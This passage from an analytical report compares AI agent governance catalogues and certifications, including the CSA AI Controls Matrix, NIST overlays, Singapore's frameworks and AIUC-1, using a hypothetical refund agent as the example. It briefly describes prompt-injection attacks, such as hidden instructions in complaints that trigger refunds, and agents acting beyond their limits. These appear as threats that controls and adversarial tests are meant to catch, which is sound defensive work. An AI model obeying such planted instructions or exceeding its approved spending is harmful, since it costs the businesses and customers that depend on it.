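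The workbook treats these as two modes. A company first establishes a baseline, then searches for gaps, assuming that something has already gone wrong. Janssen argues that boards respond better to evidence of a position they can't defend than to a list of their controls. That seems plausible, though he offers no data. Searching for gaps at least makes it easier to see how controls depend on one another.

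According to the workbook, the framework "does not prevent AI incidents". It puts a company in a better position afterwards, when a regulator asks who approved the system and on what evidence. A board may value that highly, and so may an insurer if it makes liability claims easier to defend.

### In what sense it is an index

Janssen's paper contains no results for any organisation. It describes the index as a measure of control coverage and the completeness of evidence, but gives no rule for scoring either. Readers can't tell whether a missing kill switch matters more than an outdated datasheet, or whether a strong layer can make up for a weak one.

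Apparens sells software that produces scores. Apparens' *Walk into the room with a defensible position* demonstrates it on a fictional urban-forestry business, Green Canopy Ventures, with 109 assessed controls and evidence scored on seven dimensions. Apparens' *Data handling* confirms that the software stores customers' assessment scores, but describes it as an advisory tool that currently serves individual professionals and doesn't certify anything. The software discards uploaded documents after extracting their text, so anyone checking a score would have to ask the assessed company for the originals.

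These scores would be hard to compare even if customers published them. Suppose two retailers each have 100 of the 109 controls. A simple count gives both 92%, even if one lacks nine cost controls and the other lacks nine that include the approval step and the kill switch. The AI Enterprise Control Index is a control catalogue with unusually specific evidence requirements. It is closer to a book's index than to a scoring index, because readers can use it to look up which control applies, who owns it and where the proof is.

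### The limits that Janssen states

Janssen calls the lack of empirical validation the index's most significant limitation. Nobody has published data on what the index costs to adopt, whether its controls work or whether companies that use it have better results. He adds that the other prescriptive frameworks he reviewed share this problem.

He also says that the index governs policy and doesn't specify the mechanisms that block a forbidden action in real time. Other researchers' tools could block such actions, but nobody has yet formally specified how to turn a declaration into rules for these tools, so the retailer's engineers would have to translate the table above by hand.

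The index treats suppliers as vendors to be managed, which Janssen considers a gap. The retailer sets the refund limit, the software company sets the guardrails and the AI laboratory changes the model. A supplier assurance pack can record what the software company promised. But if the laboratory updates its model, the retailer's requirements for its direct supplier may not specify who must retest the agent. Janssen thinks the companies in such arrangements need shared rules.

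In the paper, the author discloses his commercial interest and asks readers to weigh the analysis accordingly. Apparens states that it has no vendor relationships and no financial incentive in the outcome of any diagnostic, which may well be true of its findings about a particular client. But although the index is free, Apparens sells the workbook and the software, so it benefits when more companies adopt the index.

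### Is it the only one of its kind?

Janssen claims that no other available instrument combines layers that an organisation can govern, a named owner for every control, specified evidence, mandatory templates and a mapping to legal duties. He invites readers to falsify this claim.

Janssen's comparison makes this look easier to defend than it is. His table of rival indices contains two government rankings, two studies of company maturity and Stanford's annual report on AI. None is a control catalogue, so their lack of detailed controls is unsurprising. The table omits the most obvious rival, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), an industry body's catalogue of 243 control objectives. It came out in July 2025, eight months before Janssen's paper.

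| Feature | AI Enterprise Control Index | AI Controls Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Eight, by responsibility within a company | Six, by technology, from physical equipment to data |
| Owners | Roles within a company, such as chief data officer | Types of company, such as model provider or AI customer |
| Evidence | A specified record for each control | Guidelines on what auditors should inspect |
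| Templates | Eight mandatory documents | A questionnaire, but no agent declaration |
| Legal mapping | EU AI Act and two other frameworks | EU AI Act and several other frameworks |

Tripwire, a security company, lists the matrix's layers as physical, network, compute, storage, application and data. These layers are technical, so they don't meet Janssen's condition that layers should match how a company assigns responsibility.

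The matrix and Janssen's index are more evenly matched on ownership. The retailer can use the matrix to identify controls that belong to the software company, which is where Janssen's index is weakest. But the matrix doesn't specify whether the head of security or the head of data owns the retailer's own share. Its guidance on agents calls for companies to document who owns each control, but leaves the choice to them.

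The matrix's evidence requirements match the index's and sometimes go further, though unevenly. For isolated runtimes, Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check that the tool inventory is complete, take a sample and inspect penetration test results. For agents' security boundaries, the checks mostly cover usage policies, training, tool approval, monitoring and vendor documentation. A retailer could satisfy much of that without showing that its refund agent has a $500 ceiling.

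Janssen's claim is strongest for templates. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) call for security boundaries for each agent, based on access roles and data sensitivity, but don't provide a form with fields for autonomy, memory and incident triggers. The matrix's questionnaire is a kind of template, but it covers a company's controls in general.

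The legal mapping doesn't distinguish the index from the AI Controls Matrix, whose package included a mapping to the EU AI Act before Janssen's paper appeared. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a newer version that rates the gap between the Act and each control.

Taken literally, the claim holds up against the matrix, which has neither layers based on company roles nor a ready-made agent declaration. Both features of the index help a retailer assign work, but they support a much narrower claim than Janssen's statement that no other instrument occupies the same position "with comparable specificity". Comparing the index with one rival also can't establish that it is unique.

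### Whose duties the Act describes

Janssen also misreads who has which duties under the EU AI Act. He writes that Article 43 makes deployers responsible for conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. He also presents Articles 9, 11 and 12, on risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping, as the standard for deployers. Under Article 16, all of these are mainly the provider's duties. The workbook has a similar problem when it links the data lineage card to Article 10, which sets requirements for the data used to develop a system.

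Article 26 contains most of a deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months and make sure any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose. If it finds a serious incident, it must tell the provider.

Janssen's reading does fit a company that builds its own high-risk system, because that company is both provider and deployer. A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25, for example by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it.

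The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the mistake matters more for the retailer's other agents. If the retailer buys an agent to screen job applicants, it can't write the technical documentation for a model it has never been able to inspect. It can ask the provider for evidence of compliance and keep it in the supplier assurance pack. A compliance officer who followed Janssen's reading might instead spend weeks on the provider's paperwork while the retailer's own system deleted its logs after 30 days.

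## Control catalogues and the mappings between them

The AI Controls Matrix is the closest rival to Janssen's index. According to Bregkou, the current version (1.1, released in June 2026) contains 247 control objectives in 18 domains, a questionnaire of 320 questions, and separate guidance for five types of company in the AI supply chain. Many of the objectives would suit any online service, because the matrix includes the Cloud Security Alliance's whole catalogue for cloud computing. The Model Security domain adds 13 controls for risks such as poisoned models and stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

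### From an objective to an audit

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* describes four steps for using the matrix. Companies identify the AI systems to protect, select the controls that apply to their role, implement them and check the result with the questionnaire.

In the refund example, the AI laboratory is a model provider, the customer-service software company is an application provider, and the retailer is an AI customer. The matrix also covers cloud service providers and "orchestrated service providers", which run platforms that connect and manage models.

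The same control can require different work from different roles. One control, for example, requires independent audits planned according to risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) advise platform companies to put infrastructure risks first, such as weak separation between customers. An auditor at the retailer would instead check whether the company had examined its suppliers. Both companies could report that they meet the control. The guidance is less specific to roles for annual independent assessments, where the text for platform companies repeats the advice for all providers almost word for word.

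Input validation is meant to catch attacks such as an instruction hidden in a complaint, so it suits the refund agent. The table shows this control from objective to audit. The entries for the refund agent are invented.

| Stage | Input validation in the matrix | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | Check input for attacks and unwanted behaviour; filter, change or block it | Block complaints and photographs that contain hidden instructions |
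| Assessment question | An answer, with a justification and evidence | "Do you screen customers' messages and photographs for hidden instructions?" |
| Audit steps | Inspect the policy and the filter; confirm regular attack tests; check that the company acts on the findings | Read the last test report and check that the filter now blocks the messages that got through |

The question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" follows the pattern of a sample in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). A company can answer such questions itself, and the PCAOB treats an answer without evidence as the weakest type of test.

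The audit steps are much stronger. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that testers regularly attack the company's filter with images as well as text, which matters for an agent that accepts photographs of broken kettles. But the steps set no pass mark, and the retailer must define its own measures of how well the filter works. A filter that stops 60% of test attacks and one that stops 99% could therefore both satisfy the auditor.

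A control's name also doesn't always indicate where to find the relevant test. For AI customers, the audit steps for output validation include an attack test and cover "excessive agency", which means that an agent does more than its task requires. The steps on agents' security boundaries include no attack test, so a buyer who read only those would miss the more useful entry.

### Choosing controls by type of system

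The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI with overlays. An overlay is a set of controls selected and tailored for one type of system. Its author can reword controls, add explanations and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes overlays for single agents, for several agents that work together, and for other types of AI.

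NIST (2026) explains the method in an outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures. NIST starts with a list of known attacks, matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53, and tailors those controls to the use case. It assumes that the organisation already has the standard set of controls for systems where a failure would do moderate harm. For least privilege, NIST adds that an organisation should identify the minimum rights that users, services, models and data pipelines need. Similar guidance for agents might cover the refund agent's token and the stored permissions that an attacker could misuse.

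The open values matter most for comparison. If a control requires a company to review access rights "at a defined interval", one retailer can choose a week and another a year, and both comply. An overlay could recommend one interval for everyone. However, the summary table in NIST's outline marks a recommended value for only one of its eleven example controls, vulnerability scanning. For the others, it adds only explanation.

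NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. It planned to publish the first drafts by June 2026, release the volume on agents last and complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed. As of 20 October 2026, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists a concept paper and the outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. NIST renamed the project after an executive order directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the planned use cases remain the same.

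In November, NIST (2026) released a draft list of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The overlay method starts from such a list, so this one could well shape the volume on agents. NIST won't require organisations to use the overlays, and they may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so two retailers that both "use the NIST overlay" could have adopted different parts of it.

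### Choosing controls by what the agent can do

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), focuses much more on judging an agent's risk than on a fixed list of controls. Its four parts cover limiting risks before deployment, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

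Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from what its tools allow it to do. It also lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a failure. Several apply to the refund agent, which moves money, reads customers' personal data, accepts messages from strangers and issues refunds that are hard to recover. But it has only three tools, and it has a written policy to follow.

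The framework includes a case from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos scored each type of IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, and a sample of these is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

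A retailer could sort its agent's tasks in the same way. The agent might answer delivery questions alone, propose refunds for approval and never change a customer's payment details. But the Dayos tiers are open to dispute, because the difference between "access requests" and "permission modifications" isn't obvious. Dayos puts access requests in the automated tier because it considers them fully reversible, and permission modifications in the tier that the agent can't touch. Access requests may not be fully reversible, though, since withdrawing access doesn't recover data that somebody has already copied.

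IMDA's most useful advice for comparing companies is to monitor how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. These records would show, for example, whether a night shift was approving every refund within two seconds. In October 2026 the authority added a starter kit for testing agents. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* that the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* adds that Singapore is introducing accreditation for outside testing firms. If those firms used similar tests, their results might be easier to compare than companies' statements that they follow the framework.

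*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a more mechanical method, the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework. It is separate from TrustX's scheme, which is also abbreviated ARC. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Their framework selects controls mainly by an agent's capabilities, such as running code, searching the internet or making business transactions. Capabilities are a more stable basis for selection than tools, because many tools do the same job and new ones appear constantly.

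An organisation applies the framework in this order:

1. It lists the agent's components, the design of the system around it and its capabilities.
2. It looks up the associated risks in a register.
3. It scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood.
4. It keeps the risks that reach its own thresholds on both scales.
5. It adopts the controls that the register links to those risks.

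The refund agent has the business transactions capability, which carries two risks: transactions outside the approved limits and leaked payment credentials. An agent that only reads tracking numbers lacks this capability, so neither risk applies. The method is therefore good at matching controls to what each agent does, which the matrix's customer role doesn't do by itself.

Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical agents. The first, which researches a topic on the web, starts with 38 applicable risks. Ten remain after scoring, and these lead to 17 controls. The second, which writes and deploys simple web apps, starts with 48 risks and keeps 25, partly because it can do more and partly because its owner set a lower likelihood threshold, 3 instead of 4.

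That threshold makes comparison difficult. Suppose two retailers run identical refund agents and both score unauthorised refunds at 3 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The first has a likelihood threshold of 3 and must adopt controls for this risk, but the second has a threshold of 4 and need not. Across all risks, the first might have 24 of its 30 required controls (80%) and the second all 15 of its own (100%), so the first would have the lower percentage despite having nine more controls.

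Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically. In their web-research example, the ten remaining risks include some that the register assigns to tool choice, computer use and programmatic interfaces, none of which they list among the agent's capabilities. The numbering may have changed between drafts. An organisation that used those numbers to select controls could choose controls for the wrong risks.

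### How much of the matrix other frameworks cover

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that matches the controls of one framework to those of another. Publishers provide mappings so that a company that already follows one framework can see how much of another it has covered. Bregkou reports how many of the 247 controls in the AI Controls Matrix each of five other frameworks covers fully, partly or not at all.

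| Other framework | Alliance's rating | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4, German criteria for AI cloud services | Highest | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable management standard | High | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents | High | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | Moderate | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
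| NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1, guidance on AI risks | Lower | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

AIUC-1 is rated higher than the EU AI Act even though it has no match for 104 of the matrix's controls, more than the Act. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those controls to companion standards. It focuses on AI agents and relies on ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two established schemes for information security, for matters such as physical security, staff vetting and business continuity. Only seven of the gaps concern AI itself, one of which is testing how the company responds to an AI incident.

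AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 controls to the companion standards. Of the other 150, it fully covers 47%, partly covers 49% and misses 5%, which is much closer to the result for ISO/IEC 42001. "High" therefore reasonably describes how well AIUC-1 matches the AI-specific part of the matrix. But the rating would mislead a buyer whose supplier held only AIUC-1, because that certificate would not cover those 97 controls.

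The Alliance doesn't make the same allowance for every framework. Bregkou also calls the gaps in NIST's guidance intentional, since NIST leaves infrastructure security to SP 800-53, but still rates its alignment "Lower". This seems to be because AIUC-1 is a set of security controls, like the matrix, while the NIST guidance is about managing risk. The ratings combine a count with a judgement of similarity, and readers can check only the count against the table.

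The order can also change depending on whether partial matches count. AIUC-1 covers more of the matrix than the EU AI Act if only full matches count (28% against 20%), but less if partial matches are included (58% against 66%). A partial match might mean that one small detail is missing or that the two texts share little more than a topic, so neither way of counting is clearly right.

### Why coverage runs in one direction

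Suppose a short catalogue has four controls for refund agents: a spending limit, staff approval, a log and an emergency stop. A longer catalogue has the same four and six others on buildings, staff and backups. The longer catalogue covers 100% of the shorter one, but the shorter one covers only 40% of the longer one.

The Alliance's table shows only how much of the matrix appears in other frameworks. It doesn't show how much of the EU AI Act a retailer would satisfy by meeting all 247 controls. Bregkou nevertheless concludes from the ISO/IEC 42001 figures that the matrix works as an "implementation bridge" to that standard. That may be right, but supporting it requires counting how many of the standard's requirements the matrix covers.

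Partial matches create another problem, because they don't chain. Each of these invented catalogues has one control with two requirements.

| Catalogue | Requirements of its control |
|---|---|
| P | {approval, log} |
| Q | {log, alert} |
| R | {alert, stop} |

P partly matches Q because both require a log, and Q partly matches R because both require an alert. But P and R share no requirements. A consultant who linked P to R through Q would wrongly report a partial match between a retailer that approves and logs refunds and one that can detect a problem and stop the agent.

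Full coverage does carry across a chain of mappings, as long as they all run in the same direction. If Q includes everything in P, and R includes everything in Q, then R includes everything in P. But a company that has implemented P can't assume it has implemented everything in R.

The Alliance has mapped five frameworks to the matrix, which makes it a convenient hub for such links, but its totals are a poor guide to how those frameworks relate to each other. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and AIUC-1 fully covers 70. Because those figures add up to less than 247, the two could have anywhere from 0 to 70 fully covered controls in common. BSI AIC4 fully covers 210, so it must have between 108 (210 + 145 − 247) and 145 in common with ISO/IEC 42001. Finding the actual overlap requires comparing the entries one by one.

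### Who decides that two controls match

Every match depends on the mapper's interpretation. For example, the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. One mapper might count a control requiring staff approval as a full match, while another might call it partial because approval is only one way to oversee a system. The Alliance's figures are its judgements about its own catalogue, and Bregkou doesn't report how often independent mappers would agree with them.

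Two people could test this by rating the same controls separately. The share on which they agree isn't enough, because some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If a second mapper agreed with the Alliance on 80% of the 247 controls and used the three ratings in the same proportions, kappa would be 0.69 for the EU AI Act, where chance agreement would be about 37%. It would be only 0.22 for BSI AIC4, where chance agreement would be about 74% because most controls fall into one category. A buyer would therefore need to see much more than 80% agreement before relying on individual entries in the AIC4 mapping, which has the highest coverage.

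A good mapping can also go out of date. In version 1.0.3 of the matrix, listed in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, the code AIS-08 meant input validation. In version 1.1 it means API security, which covers connections between programs, and input validation has moved to AIS-09. A retailer whose contract requires its supplier to meet "AIS-08" could receive evidence about the wrong control without either company noticing. The Alliance's mapping to AIUC-1 likewise applies only to that scheme's version for the second quarter of 2026. Contracts and mappings should give the version and the control's title as well as its code.

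### When two retailers use different catalogues

Suppose an insurer is comparing two retailers with similar refund agents. Retailer A reports that it meets 90% of the AI Controls Matrix, and retailer B reports that it has every control required by Khoo and colleagues' framework. The insurer can't convert one result into the other, because A's percentage includes controls on buildings and staff, and B's result depends on the thresholds B chose.

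A control-by-control mapping can still save the insurer work. If A has shown that it meets a control, and the corresponding control in B's catalogue requires nothing more, the insurer can treat A as meeting both. Meeting a less demanding control doesn't show that A meets a more demanding one, and a partial match only identifies what the insurer should examine further. The insurer must also check that both controls apply to the retailer and not to its software supplier.

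Even a full match between controls shows only that their texts agree, and the evidence behind them may still differ. To compare the agents fairly, the insurer would have to choose a failure that matters, such as a refund triggered by a hidden instruction, find the relevant entries in both catalogues, and request the same evidence from both retailers. It could send each agent the same 200 test complaints and count how many lead to a payment.

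## What a certificate for an AI agent shows

Most buyers and insurers don't have the time or skill to send 200 test complaints to every supplier's agent. A certificate lets them rely on an assessor's work instead. But it shows only that the agent passed, so a buyer comparing two certified refund agents can't tell which did better or whether the assessors examined the same things.

### From scope to renewal

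Suppose the software company that supplies the retailer's refund agent wants a certificate. It first agrees on a scope with the assessor, meaning the systems, tools and settings the assessment will cover. If the scope includes order lookup but not refunds, the assessor will not examine the tool that moves money.

The company then gathers evidence, and an auditor compares it with the scheme's requirements. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits AI agents, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs. An auditor who reads the code can see whether the refund ceiling exists.

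Some schemes also test the agent, for example with complaints that contain hidden instructions. A certification body then decides whether the evidence and any test results are enough for a pass. The certificate needs an expiry date, because the AI laboratory could change the model a week after certification.

### What each scheme certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and processes for AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which the auditor first reviews the documents and the system's design, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate is valid for three years, with annual upkeep. A retailer could earn it with a sound process for approving new agents, even if no auditor ever tested how its customer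 service agent handles a refund request.

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, built on its AI Controls Matrix. At Level 1, a company assesses itself. Level 2 adds a third-party audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI*. The company must also submit the matrix's questionnaire, which is checked under the Alliance's "Valid-AI-ted" scheme. Level 2 therefore provides much better evidence than Level 1 about the company's management, but not necessarily about its refund agent.

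AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, certifies a named agent. It combines an audit of controls with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI, Level 1 | STAR for AI, Level 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's AI management system | A company's answers about its controls | The management system and the answers | A named agent |
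| Evidence | Documents, then proof of operation | Self-assessment | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a checked questionnaire | Audit of controls and adversarial tests |
| Who accredits the assessor | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the US and UKAS in the UK | No outside assessor | The same bodies, for the ISO/IEC 42001 audit | AIUC |

Accreditation is easy to misread because the same firms audit for several schemes. BSI's web page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises its AIUC-1 audits and also mentions that three accreditation bodies have approved BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. Those approvals are a good sign of BSI's general competence, but they don't cover its AIUC-1 work.

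### What AIUC-1 requires

The company AIUC attached the AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. That release has 51 active requirements in six domains. The questions about the refund agent are invented.

| Domain | Requirements | A question about the refund agent |
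|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Can one customer obtain another's address? |
| Security | 10 | Does a hidden instruction in a complaint get through? |
| Safety | 12 | Does the agent insult customers or give medical advice? |
| Reliability | 4 | Does it invent a refund policy or misuse the refund tool? |
| Accountability | 15 | Who approves a change of model? |
| Society | 2 | Could someone use it to plan a cyberattack? |

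Not all 51 requirements apply to every agent. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, which ones apply depends on what the agent can do, such as generate text or voice. Some requirements are optional, and mandatory ones can include supplemental controls that a company may leave out.

AIUC's example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The main controls are a list of permitted tools, limits on the rate or value of transactions, and a record of every tool call. Human approval of sensitive actions is supplemental. The software company could therefore obtain the certificate for an agent that pays out $500 without any employee seeing the case. The standard does not set an amount for transaction caps, so a cap of $10,000 could satisfy the same control as one of $100.

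The requirement that users can pause or stop an agent is also optional. The failure plans mention freezing the system, but only as an example of a remedy. Tamper-evident logs are supplemental. A buyer who wants to know whether staff can stop the refund agent, and whether the log would survive an attack, needs to see which optional items the supplier chose.

The evidence behind a pass also varies by domain. For each Society requirement, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the software company can largely rely on those. For tool calls, third parties must test the agent itself at least every three months.

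Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the usual sequence. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor.

1. The company chooses which agents to assess, usually starting with the riskiest.
2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its policies and safeguards.
3. They help the company close those gaps.
4. AIUC tests the agent against attacks and other failures.
5. An accredited firm audits the evidence.

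This typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that the agent is tested at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent. There is a full audit every year.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the test library at more than 5,000 scenarios. Many are variants of the same attack, such as a hidden instruction in several languages, so the total is a poor guide to whether the tests suit a particular agent. A refund agent needs tests of whether a $180 refund can be split in two, while a voice agent needs very different tests. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, also found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a buyer can't tell from the outside how long a certificate would remain valid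 after a failure.

### What changed in 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so another release would have been due in October 2026. Buyers should check the changelog before relying on the July text.

The January revision clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard. AIUC also merged two requirements into others in the first quarter, so raw counts from different releases are hard to compare. Later changes covered the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Under the July text, a company should restrict its agent to approved MCP servers and check the credentials used for each connection. Watching for unauthorised changes to a tool's definition after approval is only supplemental, although such a change could alter what a refund tool does.

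Mindgard reports that a recent revision also clarified agent identity. The July text describes a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity for each agent and ways to stop an agent from silently inheriting another's permissions. Both measures are supplemental, so a certified agent could still fall short of the advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend a separate identity for every agent.

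The earlier version that Resilient Cyber describes lacks the two requirements that matter most for coding agents. The first aims to prevent leaks of passwords and other secrets, for example when an agent writes a key directly into a program. The second promotes secure code, including safe database queries and checks that a suggested software package exists. A coding agent that passed under the earlier version didn't have to meet either requirement, although its maker may have met them anyway.

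### What certified companies disclose

Cursor, a coding tool, has published a fairly detailed account of its certification. Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, reports that testers ran several thousand scenarios over two rounds, covering the company's main agent products in a "representative enterprise configuration". Schellman audited the controls. Cursor passed, but Moras doesn't say how many scenarios went wrong, whether the second round followed fixes or which release of AIUC-1 applied. Cursor offers a report with the scope and detailed results through its trust portal.

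The configuration matters because customers can write their own rules for Cursor's agents and add checks around the agents' actions. A customer that does neither has a less protected agent than the one in the tests. Similarly, the software company may have tested the refund agent with a $100 approval threshold that the retailer later removes. AIUC acknowledges in its response to the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

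ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to obtain the certificate, according to Mindgard, and bought the first insurance policy linked to it. In *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that BlackLine called itself the first certified "agentic financial operations platform". A platform can contain many agents, so a finance department would need the audit report to see whether the certificate covers the agent that will handle its payments.

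### One company in several roles

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent, which one to certify and which tools and data to include. He also objects that the vendor chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason not to look too closely.

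AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that an agent be defined as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can select, order and carry out actions with some autonomy. The July requirements don't include this definition, and adding it wouldn't solve the problem of scope. The refund agent meets the definition, but its maker could still leave the refund tool out of the assessment. Requiring the scope to include every tool customers can switch on would help more.

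Zeltser sees the same problem with auditor choice in SOC 2, where promises of a "fast and easy" audit have hurt credibility. The number of AIUC-1 auditors is growing, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. More auditors could lower prices, but they also make it easier for a vendor to avoid a strict one.

The most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. The concern is greater because, according to Sigman, AIUC also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests them. If its staff advised the software company on a filter for hidden instructions, a failed test would reflect badly on their advice.

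AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The more of each loss AIUC bears, the stronger that reason is. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices policies for a partner that pays the claims, and it earns commission, part of which may depend on losses staying low.

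Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $40,000 a year from certifying the software company, a $15,000 commission on its insurance and a $5,000 bonus if claims stay low. Refusing the certificate would cost AIUC $60,000 a year. If AIUC granted it and the agent caused a $2 million loss, AIUC would lose the $5,000 bonus and the insurer would pay the claim. If AIUC had to bear a fifth of losses, the same claim would cost it $400,000. Even the first arrangement gives AIUC some reason to be careful, because it could lose its insurance partner after several bad years.

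The contract between AIUC and the insurer would show which arrangement is closer to the truth. AIUC could also publish how many certified companies buy its insurance, since an uninsured agent's losses cost AIUC nothing directly. Figures for refused applications, failed retests and withdrawn certificates would show whether it ever turns paying customers away. Better still, an independent laboratory could retest a random sample of certified agents with scenarios AIUC hadn't seen. Whether certified companies have fewer incidents is a separate, harder question, because careful companies may be more likely to apply.

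AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence". *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC gained an established partner, AICPA, in October 2026. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes their joint offering as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Since AICPA governs SOC 2, its involvement could make the audits more credible, but AIUC would still have a financial interest in the certificates and the insurance.

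### The same certificate for different agents

Suppose that in September 2026 the retailer is choosing between two software companies. Both hold AIUC-1 certificates, and both sell an agent that can issue refunds.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | December 2025, older release | August 2026, July release |
| Tools in scope | Order lookup and refunds up to $500 | Order lookup only |
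| Human approval | Selected and audited | Not selected |
| Last quarterly test | June 2026 | August 2026 |

Company B has the newer certificate and the more recent test, but neither covers refunds. Company A's certificate is more useful here, even though it is nine months old. The retailer should ask Company A for the results of its September test. It should also ask whether A's refund tool uses MCP, because the newer rules on tool connections could matter if it does.

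If the retailer were buying a coding agent instead, the release that the supplier was audited under might matter more than the scope. Two suppliers could have the same tools in scope, but only the one audited under the July release would have had to meet the requirements on secrets and secure code.

Even if two companies have the same scope and release, their agents can come to differ over time. AIUC's response lists changes that should lead to a new assessment of the affected controls, including a different model, new tools, wider permissions and higher approval thresholds. AIUC addressed this advice to financial institutions, but it applies equally to the retailer. If the retailer raises the agent's limit from $100 to $500 in October, the agent becomes riskier while the supplier's certificate stays the same.

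Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test. The retailer should also ask which release and optional controls applied. These details would let it compare the two certificates, but the comparison would rely on the underlying reports, which companies don't always publish.

### The planned annex on catastrophic risk

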